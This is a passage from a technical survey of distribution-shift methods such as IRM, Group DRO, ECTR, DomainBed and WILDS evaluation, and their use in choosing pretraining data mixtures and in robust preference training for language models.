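Unless the gradients are exactly zero, a higher $\lambda$ always means a higher penalty, so nothing in the second network's objective keeps it from raising $\lambda$ indefinitely. The existence proof avoids this by restricting the parameters to a bounded set. In practice, the final penalty strength must depend partly on the learning rate and the length of training, which the user still has to choose.

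Wang, Lai and Zhong also prove that training converges, but only with steps that shrink quickly. At step $k$ the parameters move at most $1/k^p$, with $p$ above 1. With $p = 2$, the steps cover a total distance of at most about 1.64. The parameters would therefore converge even if every step went in a random direction, and the theorem doesn't show that they reach a good solution.

In one test, they predict the prices of houses built after 1950 from those built earlier, with decades as environments. The mean squared error in the worst test environment was 0.638 for IRM, 0.564 with absolute gradients, and 0.476 with both absolute gradients and the learned $\lambda$. On the CelebA smiling task that Lin and colleagues used for ZIN, the worst accuracies were 74.1%, 74.6% and 75.6%, in the same order, with standard deviations of about two points. The main comparisons are with other invariance methods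 and don't include ERM.

### Reweighting within environments

All of these penalties use averages over an environment, which can hide a small group of difficult examples. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts*, combine the total-variation penalty with DRO inside each environment. Their method, ECTR, trains another network to give each example a weight $\rho_i^e$. The weights add up to 1 in each environment, so no environment can gain influence at the expense of another. The weighted risk $R_\rho^e = \sum_i \rho_i^e \ell_i$ then appears in both the loss and the penalty:

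$$\min_\Phi \max_{\rho,\,\lambda} \; \frac1m \sum_e \Big[ R_\rho^e + \lambda\, \big|\nabla_w R_\rho^e\big| - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\rho^e \,\|\, u^e\big) \Big],$$

where $u^e$ gives all the examples in environment $e$ equal weight. The last term keeps the weights from becoming too uneven. Without the gradient penalty, the best weights would be proportional to $\exp(\ell_i/\tau)$, as in DRO with a KL ball. If two examples have losses of 0.2 and 1.2, the second gets 2.7 times the weight of the first at $\tau = 1$, and about 22,000 times at $\tau = 0.1$.

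The next table gives results from Wang, Zhong and colleagues for the worst environment or group. All the methods except ERM had environment labels.

| Method | House prices, squared error | CelebA, accuracy (%) | Adult, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.642 | 47.1 | 78.5 |
| IRM | 0.657 | 72.2 | 78.8 |
| Total variation with learned $\lambda$ | 0.594 | 72.8 | 81.1 |
| ECTR | 0.546 | 73.6 | 81.3 |

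ECTR has the best result in each column, but its lead over the 2025 method is always within one standard deviation. The two papers share three authors and use the same house-price and CelebA tasks, yet the 2025 method scored 0.476 on house prices and 75.6% on CelebA in the earlier paper, both better than ECTR's results here. Differences between experimental runs and set-ups can therefore be larger than the improvement from the new method.

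The large gap to ERM on CelebA also calls for caution, because it is unclear how much the ERM models were tuned, and ERM's results on another CelebA task depended heavily on tuning. On Adult, the gap is under three points, and better tuning could plausibly close it. The 2026 paper reports no ERM results for its image benchmarks, which include PACS and NICO.

Wang, Zhong and colleagues tested the parts of ECTR on synthetic data in which the spurious relation reversed and the features became noisier. In the hardest version, worst-group accuracy was 68.4% for the full method and 60.5% when the weights affected the loss but not the penalty. This supports using the same weights in both. The evidence for using uneven weights at all is weaker, because in separate runs on the same version, a $\tau$ so high that the weights were almost equal gave 69.0%.

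ECTR avoids ordinary DRO's tendency to put extra weight on mislabelled examples. When the researchers flipped 10% of the CelebA training labels, a rule that trained only on the 40% of examples with the highest losses gave the flipped ones 2.1 times their proportional share of the weight, while ECTR gave them 0.99 times. A likely reason is that ECTR's weighting network receives only the input, so it can't easily distinguish a mislabelled face from a similar one with the correct label. Worst-environment accuracy was 51.5% for ECTR, 44.5% for the 40% rule and 50.3% with equal weights.

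Another experiment assigned environment labels to examples at random to test whether the real labels mattered. On house prices, ECTR's worst error rose from 0.599 to 0.682. On Adult, its worst-group accuracy was 81.7% with the real labels and 81.8% with the random ones, so any gain there doesn't come from finding features that are stable across the real groups.

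## Choosing hyperparameters and testing whether the method helped

Every method so far has settings the user must choose, such as a radius, a penalty weight or a stopping point. In ordinary machine learning, people try several values and keep the one with the highest accuracy on validation data, which come from the same distribution as the test data. For OOD generalisation, the distribution at deployment is unknown, so the user has to choose the settings on some other data, and which data they use can determine whether IRM appears to beat ERM.

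### Three rules for choosing settings

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares three rules for model selection. The most common is to set aside part of each training environment, pool these parts, and keep the model with the highest accuracy on the pool. This assumes that the test data resemble the training data.

Another rule is to hold out whole environments. With four training hospitals, we train four models for each choice of hyperparameters, leaving out a different hospital each time, and average the models' accuracies on the hospitals they weren't trained on. We then retrain on all four hospitals using the hyperparameters with the highest average. This assumes that the training and test hospitals come from one larger population, so that a new hospital differs from the training hospitals about as much as they differ from each other.

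The last rule uses labelled validation data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and don't consider it a valid way to compare methods, because a real user wouldn't have the data. It does show what a method could achieve if someone found good settings. To limit the advantage, they evaluate each algorithm on these data only 20 times, once per combination of settings, and don't allow early stopping.

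Colored MNIST, where colour is a reliable predictor of the label in training but usually wrong in the test, shows why the choice of rule matters. The table gives the accuracy three idealised models would have under each rule.

| The model uses | Pooled training environments (%) | Worst training environment (%) | One environment held out (%) | Test environment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 85 | 80 | 85 | 10 |
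| Shape | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Neither | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

We choose the shape-based model only if we select hyperparameters on the test environment. Under the other rules, we would reject a penalty weight that makes IRM work, because it lowers validation accuracy. Holding out an environment for validation also leaves only one for training here, and IRM needs at least two to tell colour from shape.

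Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found this reversal in trained networks. For each of the three environments, they trained on the other two and tested on the one left out, then averaged the results. Their version of Group DRO treats each environment as a group.

| Rule, on Colored MNIST | ERM (%) | IRM (%) | Group DRO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training environments | 52.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |
| One environment held out | 34.2 | 36.3 | 32.2 |
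| Test environment | 58.5 | 70.2 | 61.2 |

IRM is level with ERM under the first rule and almost 12 points ahead under the last. The averages also don't show where the models fail. When the training data includes the environment with reversed colours, colour predicts the label correctly in only 45% or 50% of the pooled images, so ERM can learn shape and reach about 75% accuracy. It fails only when the reversed environment is used for testing. Two scores of 75% and one of 10% average 53.3%, close to the 52.0% in the table.

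### DomainBed

These results come from DomainBed, a test suite that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built because earlier papers had used different networks, datasets and selection rules, and some hadn't explained how they chose their settings. Two of its seven image datasets, Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, are synthetic. PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet mix photographs with drawings and other styles, VLCS combines several collections of photographs, and Terra Incognita contains the wildlife photographs from Beery and colleagues.

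The researchers compared nine algorithms, trying 20 random combinations of hyperparameters for each algorithm and test environment. They ran the whole study three times, with new hyperparameters, starting weights and data splits each time, so that a lucky search would show up as variation between runs. In total, they trained 45,900 networks. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 on every dataset except the two MNIST ones.

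| Rule, average over seven datasets | ERM (%) | IRM (%) | Group DRO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training environments | 67.0 | 66.0 | 65.5 |
| One environment held out | 63.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 |
| Test environment | 68.9 | 69.2 | 68.4 |

Under the first rule, no algorithm beat ERM by more than 0.2 points. A single dataset can decide the ranking when scores are averaged over seven datasets. IRM's small lead in the last row comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, ERM averaged 70.7% and IRM about 69%. Most of ERM's lead in the first row comes from DomainNet, where ERM scored 41.2%, IRM 35.7% and Group DRO 33.7%.

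ERM also beat the best results that earlier papers had reported for more elaborate methods, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS and 67.5% to 65.5% on Office-Home. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that their larger network, stronger data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes) and careful tuning explain this. They leave open whether the other methods can improve on ERM, and they recommend that anyone who proposes an algorithm also specify how to choose its settings. The published version of *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* covers fourteen algorithms.

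At least one group has since claimed better results. In 2022, Ramé and colleagues reported that Fishr, their penalty on differences in gradient variance, was the only method to beat ERM consistently on all five of DomainBed's real datasets.

### WILDS

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization", which introduced DomainBed, questions whether the benchmark's tasks are realistic, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would label some cartoons. WILDS uses shifts that occur in practice, and two of its ten datasets show how differently the methods can perform.

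Camelyon17-WILDS has 455,954 small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, which differ mainly in how they stain and scan the tissue. A model must say whether each image contains tumour, and it is tested on images from a hospital absent from the training data. CivilComments-WILDS has 448,000 online comments, which a model must classify as toxic or not. This is a subpopulation shift, in which the test comments mention the same eight demographic identities as the training comments. The toxic and non-toxic comments that mention each identity form 16 groups, and the model's score is its lowest accuracy on any group.

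| Accuracy (%), with standard deviation between runs | New hospital | Worst group of comments |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.3 (6.4) | 56.0 (3.6) |
| IRM | 64.2 (8.1) | 66.3 (2.1) |
| Group DRO | 68.4 (7.3) | 70.0 (2.0) |

ERM's accuracy was 93.2% on further images from the training hospitals and about 23 points lower at the new hospital. Neither method recovered any of that loss. On the comments, where ERM's average accuracy was 92.2%, both methods clearly helped. However, Koh and colleagues attribute IRM's gain to their implementation, which sampled comments from the minority groups more often. ERM with the same sampling might have done as well, so a comparison with plain ERM alone cannot separate the effect of IRM's penalty from the effect of the sampling.

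CivilComments was the exception. On the other nine datasets, ERM scored higher than Group DRO, and it scored higher than IRM on all eight where the researchers tested both. Some differences were small, but on the wildlife photographs ERM scored 31.0 and IRM 15.1 on a measure that gives rare species the same weight as common ones.

Koh and colleagues chose settings on validation data from environments outside both the training and test sets, such as a separate set of cameras. In their experiments, this worked at least as well as validating on the training environments. In DomainBed, validating on a held-out environment worked worse. Koh and colleagues suggest that the number of environments may explain the disagreement. The wildlife dataset has 323 cameras, so a few held-out cameras are a fair sample of new ones. DomainBed's PACS dataset has only four styles, and performance on sketches is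 a poor guide to performance on photographs.

A model may be less accurate in the test environment because that environment is harder, rather than because the distribution shifted. Where they have enough data, Koh and colleagues check this by adding examples from the test distribution to the training set and testing on the same distribution as before. For the satellite images of land use, this raised accuracy in the worst region from 32.3% to 48.6%. The shift therefore accounts for about 16 percentage points of the error in that region, and the remaining errors have other causes.

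They also examined records of police stops in New York, where the task was to predict whether a person carried a weapon. The models were much less accurate for some racial groups and locations, but training specifically on those groups didn't reduce the gap. The labels seem to be noisier for those groups, possibly because of biased policing, and no method for distribution shift could be expected to fix that.

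### Newer models

DomainBed and WILDS date from 2020, and much larger pretrained models are now available. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that DomainBed's protocol doesn't establish which pretrained weights are acceptable. If the pretraining data contain images like those in the test environment, the environment isn't really unseen, and a high score may reflect the pretraining more than the method.

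Pretraining can also make it hard to tell why accuracy improved. On HyperAI's *Domain Generalization On Terraincognita*, a leaderboard for the wildlife photographs, the top entry reaches 69.6% accuracy, compared with 47.2% for ERM in DomainBed. That entry combines two methods with ConvNeXt-B, a newer network than ResNet-50. None of the top six entries is plain ERM on the same network, so the leaderboard doesn't show how much the methods contributed.

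As Yang and colleagues raised the share of misleading images in the fine-tuning data from 0% to 100%, Llama 3.2 (11 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion) became more accurate on new kinds of misleading cue but less accurate on ordinary images. Reporting only one of these changes would misrepresent the effect of fine-tuning.

*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) considers an easier setting, where a few unlabelled images from the test environment are available during training. Even with these images, several established methods did worse than ERM. The paper's own method, a form of DRO, improved on ERM by 38.9% on Waterbirds, 49.5% on CelebA and 6.6% on Colored MNIST. But ERM didn't use the unlabelled images, so these gains don't show how well DRO would do without them.

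None of this repeats the DomainBed comparison with current models. In 2025, Yoshida and Slavakis still cited the 2020 DomainBed study as their evidence on how IRM variants compare with a well-tuned ERM. It therefore remains largely unknown whether IRM or Group DRO improves a large pretrained model under equal tuning.

### Do the methods fail, or do the benchmarks?

The DomainBed and WILDS results may mean that the methods don't work. Alternatively, using spurious features may not lower a model's score on most of these datasets, in which case a method that removes them would not raise it.

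The dispute centres on a pattern that Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, documented with more than 3,000 trained models. On many datasets, a model's accuracy on the training distribution predicts its accuracy on the new one almost exactly. If $A$ is the first accuracy and $A'$ the second, then

$$\operatorname{probit}(A') \approx a\,\operatorname{probit}(A) + b,$$

where the probit function stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and $a$ and $b$ are the same for all the models. (It is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable.) The share of variance that this line explained was 98.4% for satellite images from later years and 99.6% for a second test set for ImageNet. For wildlife photographs from new cameras, it was 88.1% for pretrained models and 53.6% for models trained from scratch, which followed a different line.

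Changing the size of the model, its regularisation, the length of training or the amount of data moved models along the line but not off it. A stricter test of a method is therefore whether it raises a model above the line. Suppose that $a = 1$ and $b = -0.5$. Models with 90% accuracy on the training distribution should then reach about 78% on the new one, and models with 95% should reach about 87%. If a method scores 95% and 87%, better ordinary training could have achieved the same result. A method that scores 90% and 84% has achieved something more, because its accuracy on the new distribution is about six points higher than the line predicts.

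When the models that do best on the training environments usually also do best on new ones, validation on the training environments is a good way to choose hyperparameters. The choices of selection rule and benchmark therefore both depend on whether what the model learned in training helps or hurts its accuracy in the new environment.

Colored MNIST shows that a spurious feature can become less reliable and still predict better than a stable one. Suppose colour is right 85% of the time in the pooled training data and 78% in a new environment, while shape is right 75% of the time in both. The colour-based model is still more accurate than the shape-based model in both places. The shape-based model does better in the new environment only if colour is right less than 75% of the time there.

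Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive general conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features, and accuracy on the line disappears. They then audited leading datasets and found that most still follow the line, which makes them unsuitable for testing methods such as IRM. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes the kind of case they think benchmarks should include. As in the earlier X-ray example, a model used chest tubes as a sign of disease, in this case a collapsed lung, so it could miss patients who hadn't yet been treated.

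The DomainBed paper had similarly observed that in all its datasets except Colored MNIST, the environment changes what the images look like but probably not how they relate to the labels. Ramé and colleagues call the first kind of change diversity shift and distinguish it from correlation shift, in which associations change, such as that between colour and digit. *OoD Bench* (2022) also separates two dimensions of shift. Later datasets don't necessarily test correlation shift better. *NICO++* (2023) presents its large covariate shift and small concept shift as advantages, but a dataset could have both while the link between background and label stays much the same.

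Even the choice of environments within one dataset can hide the problem. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) adds a fourth environment to Colored MNIST. When colour predicts the label correctly in 70% of the new environment's images, the methods still fail badly on the environment with reversed colours, but when that figure is only 20%, their worst result is close to their typical one. With the reversed environment held out for testing, colour predicts the label correctly in 80% of the pooled training images in the first case and 63% in the second. Shape does so in 75% in both cases, so ordinary training already favours shape in the second.

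An average over a test set can also hide a spurious feature. Suppose one model has 80% accuracy on the training distribution and scores 70% and 60% on two halves of the new data. A second model has 90% accuracy on the training distribution and scores 90% and 50% on the same halves. The second model's average on the new data is higher, at 70% rather than 65%, as the line predicts, but it does worse on one half. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method for finding such subsets. In widely used benchmarks, some of these subsets contained more than half of the test data. According to MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the researchers separated out the examples that models most often got wrong, to avoid confusing spurious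 features with images that are simply hard. Because OODSelect searches for these subsets, its results don't show how often a user will encounter data like this.

The lack of a linear relationship between in-distribution and OOD accuracy doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either. On Camelyon17, models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% at the new one. Since some reached 95%, the new hospital isn't inherently harder. Much of this variation remained after Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs. But Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data together with irrelevant features can be enough to break the linear relationship. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, raise a related doubt about question-answering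 language models, and compare their scores on OOD datasets with already documented failures.

The criticism of the benchmarks is convincing for DomainBed's averages, because six of its seven datasets are poor tests of whether IRM removes spurious features. But this isn't evidence that IRM works. On Colored MNIST, the one dataset where relying on colour clearly lowers test accuracy, IRM beat ERM by a wide margin only with settings chosen on test data. A better benchmark wouldn't solve the problem of choosing settings without test data. The advice from 2020 that a well-tuned ERM is hard to beat also still holds for users whose new data resemble DomainBed's real datasets.

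### A test procedure

The following procedure draws on these studies. Suppose we have tissue images from five hospitals and want to know whether IRM or Group DRO would help at a sixth.

We set one hospital aside for the final test and choose the hyperparameters by holding out each of the other four in turn. This selection rule is unreliable with only two or three hospitals, and collecting data from more hospitals is then better than refining the search. We write down the rule before training and use the test hospital once per finished model, not to decide when to stop training.

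**Baselines.** We try as many hyperparameter combinations for ERM as for the new method, with the same pretrained network and data augmentation. We also train a balanced ERM, which samples equally from each class and hospital, or from each group if we have group labels. The CivilComments results show why we need this baseline. If the balanced ERM does as well as IRM, we don't need IRM's penalty. Retraining the last layer on balanced data is another useful comparison that takes little compute.

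Trying 20 combinations of settings with each of four hospitals held out takes 80 training runs per method, and five final runs bring the total to 85. Four methods (ERM, balanced ERM, IRM and Group DRO) therefore take 340 runs, or 1,700 if we repeat everything with each of the five hospitals as the test hospital. With a large model we would have to try fewer combinations, but the same number for every method.

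Results on Camelyon17 varied so much between random seeds that a single run of each method would not be enough to compare them reliably. With three runs of each, the standard error of the difference between ERM and IRM would be about 6 points, as large as the difference itself. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 27 runs of each.

Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared IRM with ERM on a simpler dataset, a version of Colored MNIST, using five seeds. IRM reached 72% and ERM 69% with 500 training images, and 91% and 90% with 2,000. The standard errors of these differences are about 1.5 and 0.7 points, so neither lead is certain. A model trained on greyscale images reached 82% and 93%, which suggests that more data helped more than IRM did. Running extra seeds doesn't measure how much results vary between hospitals, however, so it is worth rotating the test hospital if feasible.

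We report the average accuracy over test hospitals, the accuracy at the worst one, and the accuracy on new images from the training hospitals. If a method improves the worst result but lowers the average, the user needs to know both. We also plot accuracy at the test hospital against accuracy at the training hospitals for every model from the hyperparameter search, to see whether the method's models lie above the line formed by ERM's models or on it. A model above the line is more accurate at the test hospital than ERM models with the same accuracy at the training hospitals.

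If a method does badly, we also want to know where the error arises. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) proposes splitting the error into components. A simple version is to compare errors on the training images, on other images from the same hospitals, and on images from the new hospital. A high error on the training images means that the penalty or regularisation is too strong, a problem unrelated to the new hospital.

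**A synthetic shift.** Real hospitals differ in unknown ways, so we also add a difference that we control. We could put a small mark on the training images that agrees with the label 90% of the time at one hospital and 80% at another. We then test each model on images where the mark agrees with the label and on images where it doesn't. If these accuracies are $A_1$ and $A_0$, accuracy in an environment where the mark agrees in a share $q$ of cases is

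$$A(q) = q A_1 + (1-q) A_0.$$

The difference $A_1 - A_0$ measures how much the model relies on the mark. Suppose ERM has $A_1 = 95\%$ and $A_0 = 40\%$, while IRM has $A_1 = 80\%$ and $A_0 = 78\%$. At $q = 0.9$, ERM's overall accuracy is 89.5% and IRM's is 79.8%. At $q = 0.1$, ERM's is 45.5% and IRM's is 78.2%. The two are equal at $q \approx 0.72$, so IRM is the better choice only if we expect the mark to agree with the label less than about 72% of the time. Comparing IRM with a model trained without any marks shows how much accuracy IRM loses.

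*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) runs a similar test with colour and shape. Colour matches the label with probability $p$ in the training data and $1-p$ in the test data. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.98, ERM's test accuracy falls to 14%, while that of a model restricted to shape stays near 85%.

If a model trained with ERM doesn't rely on our mark, the test is too easy and we need a stronger or more visible mark. A method that succeeds on the mark may still fail on real differences between hospitals. Zhou and colleagues note that simple spurious features with a strong shift, like the colour in Colored MNIST, suit these methods better than the subtle, many-sided shifts in DomainBed.

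The most direct way to check whether the penalty had any effect is to retrain with its weight set to zero and otherwise the same settings and seeds. If predictions at the held-out hospital hardly change, the penalty had little or no effect. The penalty may also have done nothing if the hyperparameter search selects the smallest weight available, or if shuffling the hospital labels between images gives the same result.

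A penalty close to zero can be misleading, because a model can also achieve it by memorising the training images. Yoshida and Slavakis point out that the penalty can still be large in a test environment, so we can compute it at a hospital held out during the search. If it is close to zero at the training hospitals but much larger at the held-out one, the model has satisfied the constraint only on its training data. For Group DRO, the equivalent warning sign is a training loss near zero in every group.

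## Use in training language models

Groups and environments are harder to define for language models than for photographs of birds, because the training text covers almost every topic and users differ in what they ask and which answers they prefer. Researchers have applied DRO to shifts in topic, users and the difficulty of the problems used in training. They have used invariance mainly to stop training from rewarding superficial features such as answer length. Most experiments use models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by 2026 standards.

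### Choosing the mixture of pretraining text

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text from many domains, such as web pages, Wikipedia and computer code. Its developers have to decide what proportion of the text to take from each domain. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) uses Group DRO to choose these proportions, called domain weights. It trains a robust model but keeps only the resulting domain weights.

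The method starts with a small reference model, trained in the ordinary way on a default mixture. A second small model, the proxy, then trains with Group DRO, with each domain as a group. The objective uses the excess loss, which is the proxy's average loss per token minus the reference model's:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\alpha \in \Delta_k} \sum_{i=1}^k \alpha_i \big[ L_i(\theta) - L_i(\mathrm{ref}) \big],$$

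where $\alpha_i$ is the weight of domain $i$ and $k$ is the number of domains. The subtraction deals with a weakness that Piratla and colleagues found in Group DRO, which can spend all its effort on a group whose loss can't fall.

Suppose the proxy's losses are 3.0 on web pages, 1.2 on mathematics and 4.0 on chat logs, and the reference model's are 2.7, 1.15 and 3.98. Chat logs have the highest loss, but the two models' losses on them are nearly equal. One update from equal weights, with a step size of 1, would give chat logs 70% of the weight if it used the proxy's plain losses. If it used the excess losses (proxy minus reference) of 0.3, 0.05 and 0.02, web pages would get the largest share, at 39%.

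The algorithm sets any negative excess loss on a token to zero and mixes a tiny uniform share into the domain weights so that none vanishes. It then averages the weights over the whole run. The large model trains in the ordinary way on text sampled in proportion to these averages.

Xie and colleagues used proxy and reference models of 280 million parameters to choose domain weights for training a model of 8 billion. Trained on the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 domains, the large model's average accuracy on five tasks, mostly question answering, was 6.5 percentage points higher than that of an equally large model trained on the Pile's default mixture. It matched that model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Training the two small models took 8% as much computation as training the large one.

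Pile-CC, a broad collection of web pages, rose from 11% to 61% of the training text, while scientific papers from ArXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. The model still predicted text better than the baseline in every domain. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable domains need few examples, and that training on the domains in between also helps with the others.

The weights seem less precise than this success implies. A proxy with 1 billion parameters put most of the extra weight on a different collection of web text. With that proxy or one of 150 million parameters, the 8-billion-parameter model still matched the baseline's accuracy almost twice as fast, but the 2.6-times speed-up came only with the best proxy size. The choice of baseline also matters. On another dataset, with uniform weights as the baseline, one round of the method brought no clear gain in accuracy.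 After a second round, which used the first round's weights as its baseline, the model did about as well as one trained with weights that Google researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

The robust models themselves were less successful. The next table gives the average loss per token in the worst domain, where lower is better.

| Model size | Default mixture | Group DRO proxy | Ordinary training with DoReMi weights |
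|---|---|---|---|
| 280 million | 2.39 | 2.33 | 2.19 |
| 1 billion | 1.94 | 2.11 | 1.92 |

At 1 billion parameters, Group DRO did worse than ordinary training on the measure it is meant to improve. Xie and colleagues suspect that this is because the proxy model is trained by weighting the loss, whereas the final model is trained by sampling more text from the favoured domains.

### Later comparisons of mixtures

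In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared DoReMi and other mixing methods with sampling equally from every domain. They trained models of 160 million parameters on six combinations of domains from SlimPajama, another public collection. No existing method consistently beat equal sampling on average perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. In the worst case, one method's perplexity was 6.9 points higher than that of equal sampling.

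To explain this, Chen and colleagues write the methods as different assumptions about how the mixture affects the loss. For several of them, including DoReMi, the assumption has the form

$$L_i^{t+1} = L_i^t - b^t \sum_j A_{ij}^t\, p_j^t,$$

where $p_j^t$ is the share of domain $j$ at step $t$, $b^t$ is a scaling factor, and $A_{ij}^t$ measures how much training on domain $j$ helps with domain $i$. In DoReMi, $A_{ij}^t$ is zero whenever $i$ and $j$ differ, so the update ignores any help that one domain gives another. Yet Xie and colleagues rely on exactly that kind of help to explain why all 22 domains improved.

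Chen and colleagues propose Aioli, a method that estimates $A$ during training. It beat equal sampling on all six combinations, by 0.27 points on average. The tests measured average performance, whereas DoReMi targets the worst domain, and they used models one-fiftieth the size of the 8-billion-parameter model in DoReMi's main experiment. They cast doubt on DoReMi as a general way to choose a mixture but did not rerun that experiment.

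Newer methods often look for the mixture with the best predicted performance instead of guarding against the worst domain. RegMix, a baseline in *CausalMix* (2026) along with DoReMi, trains many small models on different mixtures and fits a regression that predicts how well other mixtures would do. *FastMix* (2026) trains one small model instead of RegMix's 512, and reports an average score of 48.2 on 14 benchmarks, against 47.2 for RegMix. In *TANDEM* (2026), whose baselines include DoReMi, the new method had a clear advantage for a 160-million-parameter model only when training data were limited.

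A fixed mixture may be a mistake, because the text that helps most early in training may not help most later. *RegMix-D* (2026) changes the mixture during training and reports better results than RegMix for a 1-billion-parameter model on the Pile, in validation loss and on 13 other tasks. DoReMi's weights also change while the proxy trains, but the method then averages them into one fixed mixture. *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers must also rerun DoReMi whenever their datasets change.

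### Protecting groups of users

After pretraining, developers commonly show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which they prefer. Preference training then makes the model more likely to give the preferred kind of answer, either by using a reward model that learns to score answers or by training directly on the comparisons, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO).

For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, the DPO loss is

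$$\ell = -\log \sigma(\beta h), \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, $\pi_\theta$ gives the probability of an answer under the model in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives it under the model before preference training. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model moves from its starting point.

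Suppose 70% of annotators prefer answer A and the rest prefer B. With A as the preferred answer, $\sigma(\beta h)$ is the model's implied preference for A, and the average loss is lowest when this is 0.7. The loss is then 0.36 for the annotators who prefer A and 1.20 for those who prefer B. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) instead minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss. Its uncertainty set contains every mixture of the groups, as in Group DRO. In this example, the implied preference becomes 0.5 and both groups have a loss of 0.69.

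Their method also adds the user's group to the prompt, so the model can give different answers to different groups. A model flexible enough to fit every group separately would not need group weights, just as Group DRO did not help in the two-bit problem when the groups were the two colours. The weights can help only when the model has too little capacity or training time to fit every group well.

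Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, the preferred answer was the country's most common one and the rejected answer was another option chosen at random. The baseline was IPO, a relative of DPO that uses the squared loss $(h - 1/(2\beta))^2$. Over five runs, the robust version of IPO had a lower loss and higher accuracy on the country where the model performed worst, and the losses differed less between countries. Because the preferred answers reflect the majority view in each country, this setup does not help people who disagree with that view.

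In simulations with two groups, the robust method also outperformed weighting each group in inverse proportion to its size, especially when one group's preferences were harder to learn. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers little advantage when the groups are the same size and their preferences are equally hard to learn.

### Preference training without groups

Methods that consider all distributions within a certain distance of the preference data need no group labels. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) takes this approach with Dr. DPO, which adds a single line of code to DPO. The paper reports better control of sentiment and better answers in short dialogues, with and without noise in the preference labels. The tests with noisy labels cover mistakes in the training data, but they don't show how the method performs when new users have different preferences.

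Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, address that second problem with two methods. KLDPO uses a KL ball and gives each comparison $i$ a weight proportional to $\exp(\ell_i/\tau)$. WDPO uses a Wasserstein ball, which it approximates by adding a penalty on how sharply the loss changes with the input:

$$\frac1n \sum_i \ell_i + \rho \sqrt{\frac1n \sum_i \lVert \nabla_z \ell_i \rVert^2}.$$

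The theorem behind this approximation assumes a radius $\rho$ that shrinks as the amount of data grows. Like the guarantee for the variance penalty, it therefore doesn't cover a real shift in preferences.

Xu and colleagues also prove bounds on the error in the parameters for a simplified model in which only the last layer changes. With $n$ the amount of data, the bound shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$ for both robust methods, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO. Halving the bound takes 16 times as much data for the robust methods, rather than 4 times. They leave open whether a better analysis could improve the rate for the robust methods to match that of ordinary DPO.

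To test a shift in preferences, they trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to prefer text that expressed mostly fear, then moved the test preferences towards anger. DPO did best when the test preferences matched the training ones but got worse as the two diverged, while both robust methods stayed stable. In a second test, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the robust methods beat DPO on all five measures of quality, three of which were not used in training. The preferences in that test came from a reward model, so the shift was between its scores for qualities such as honesty and coherence, not between groups of people.

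They also ran the trained models on standard benchmarks. The table gives three of the six scores, in per cent.

| Llama model and method | Following instructions | Mathematics | Multistep reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, DPO | 55 | 8 | 36 |
| 3 billion, WDPO | 62 | 6 | 36 |
| 3 billion, KLDPO | 74 | 19 | 35 |
| 8 billion, DPO | 62 | 3 | 44 |
| 8 billion, KLDPO ($\tau = 0.01$) | 75 | 22 | 36 |

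On the other three benchmarks, these methods differed from DPO by at most four points. The comparison does not include the models before preference training, so KLDPO may have improved the larger model's mathematical ability, or DPO may have damaged an ability that KLDPO preserved. The second explanation is plausible because 3% is a low score for an 8-billion-parameter model.

The values of $\tau$ are also surprisingly small. At $\tau = 0.01$, a comparison whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times as much weight. One wrongly labelled comparison could therefore dominate a batch unless the losses are nearly equal.

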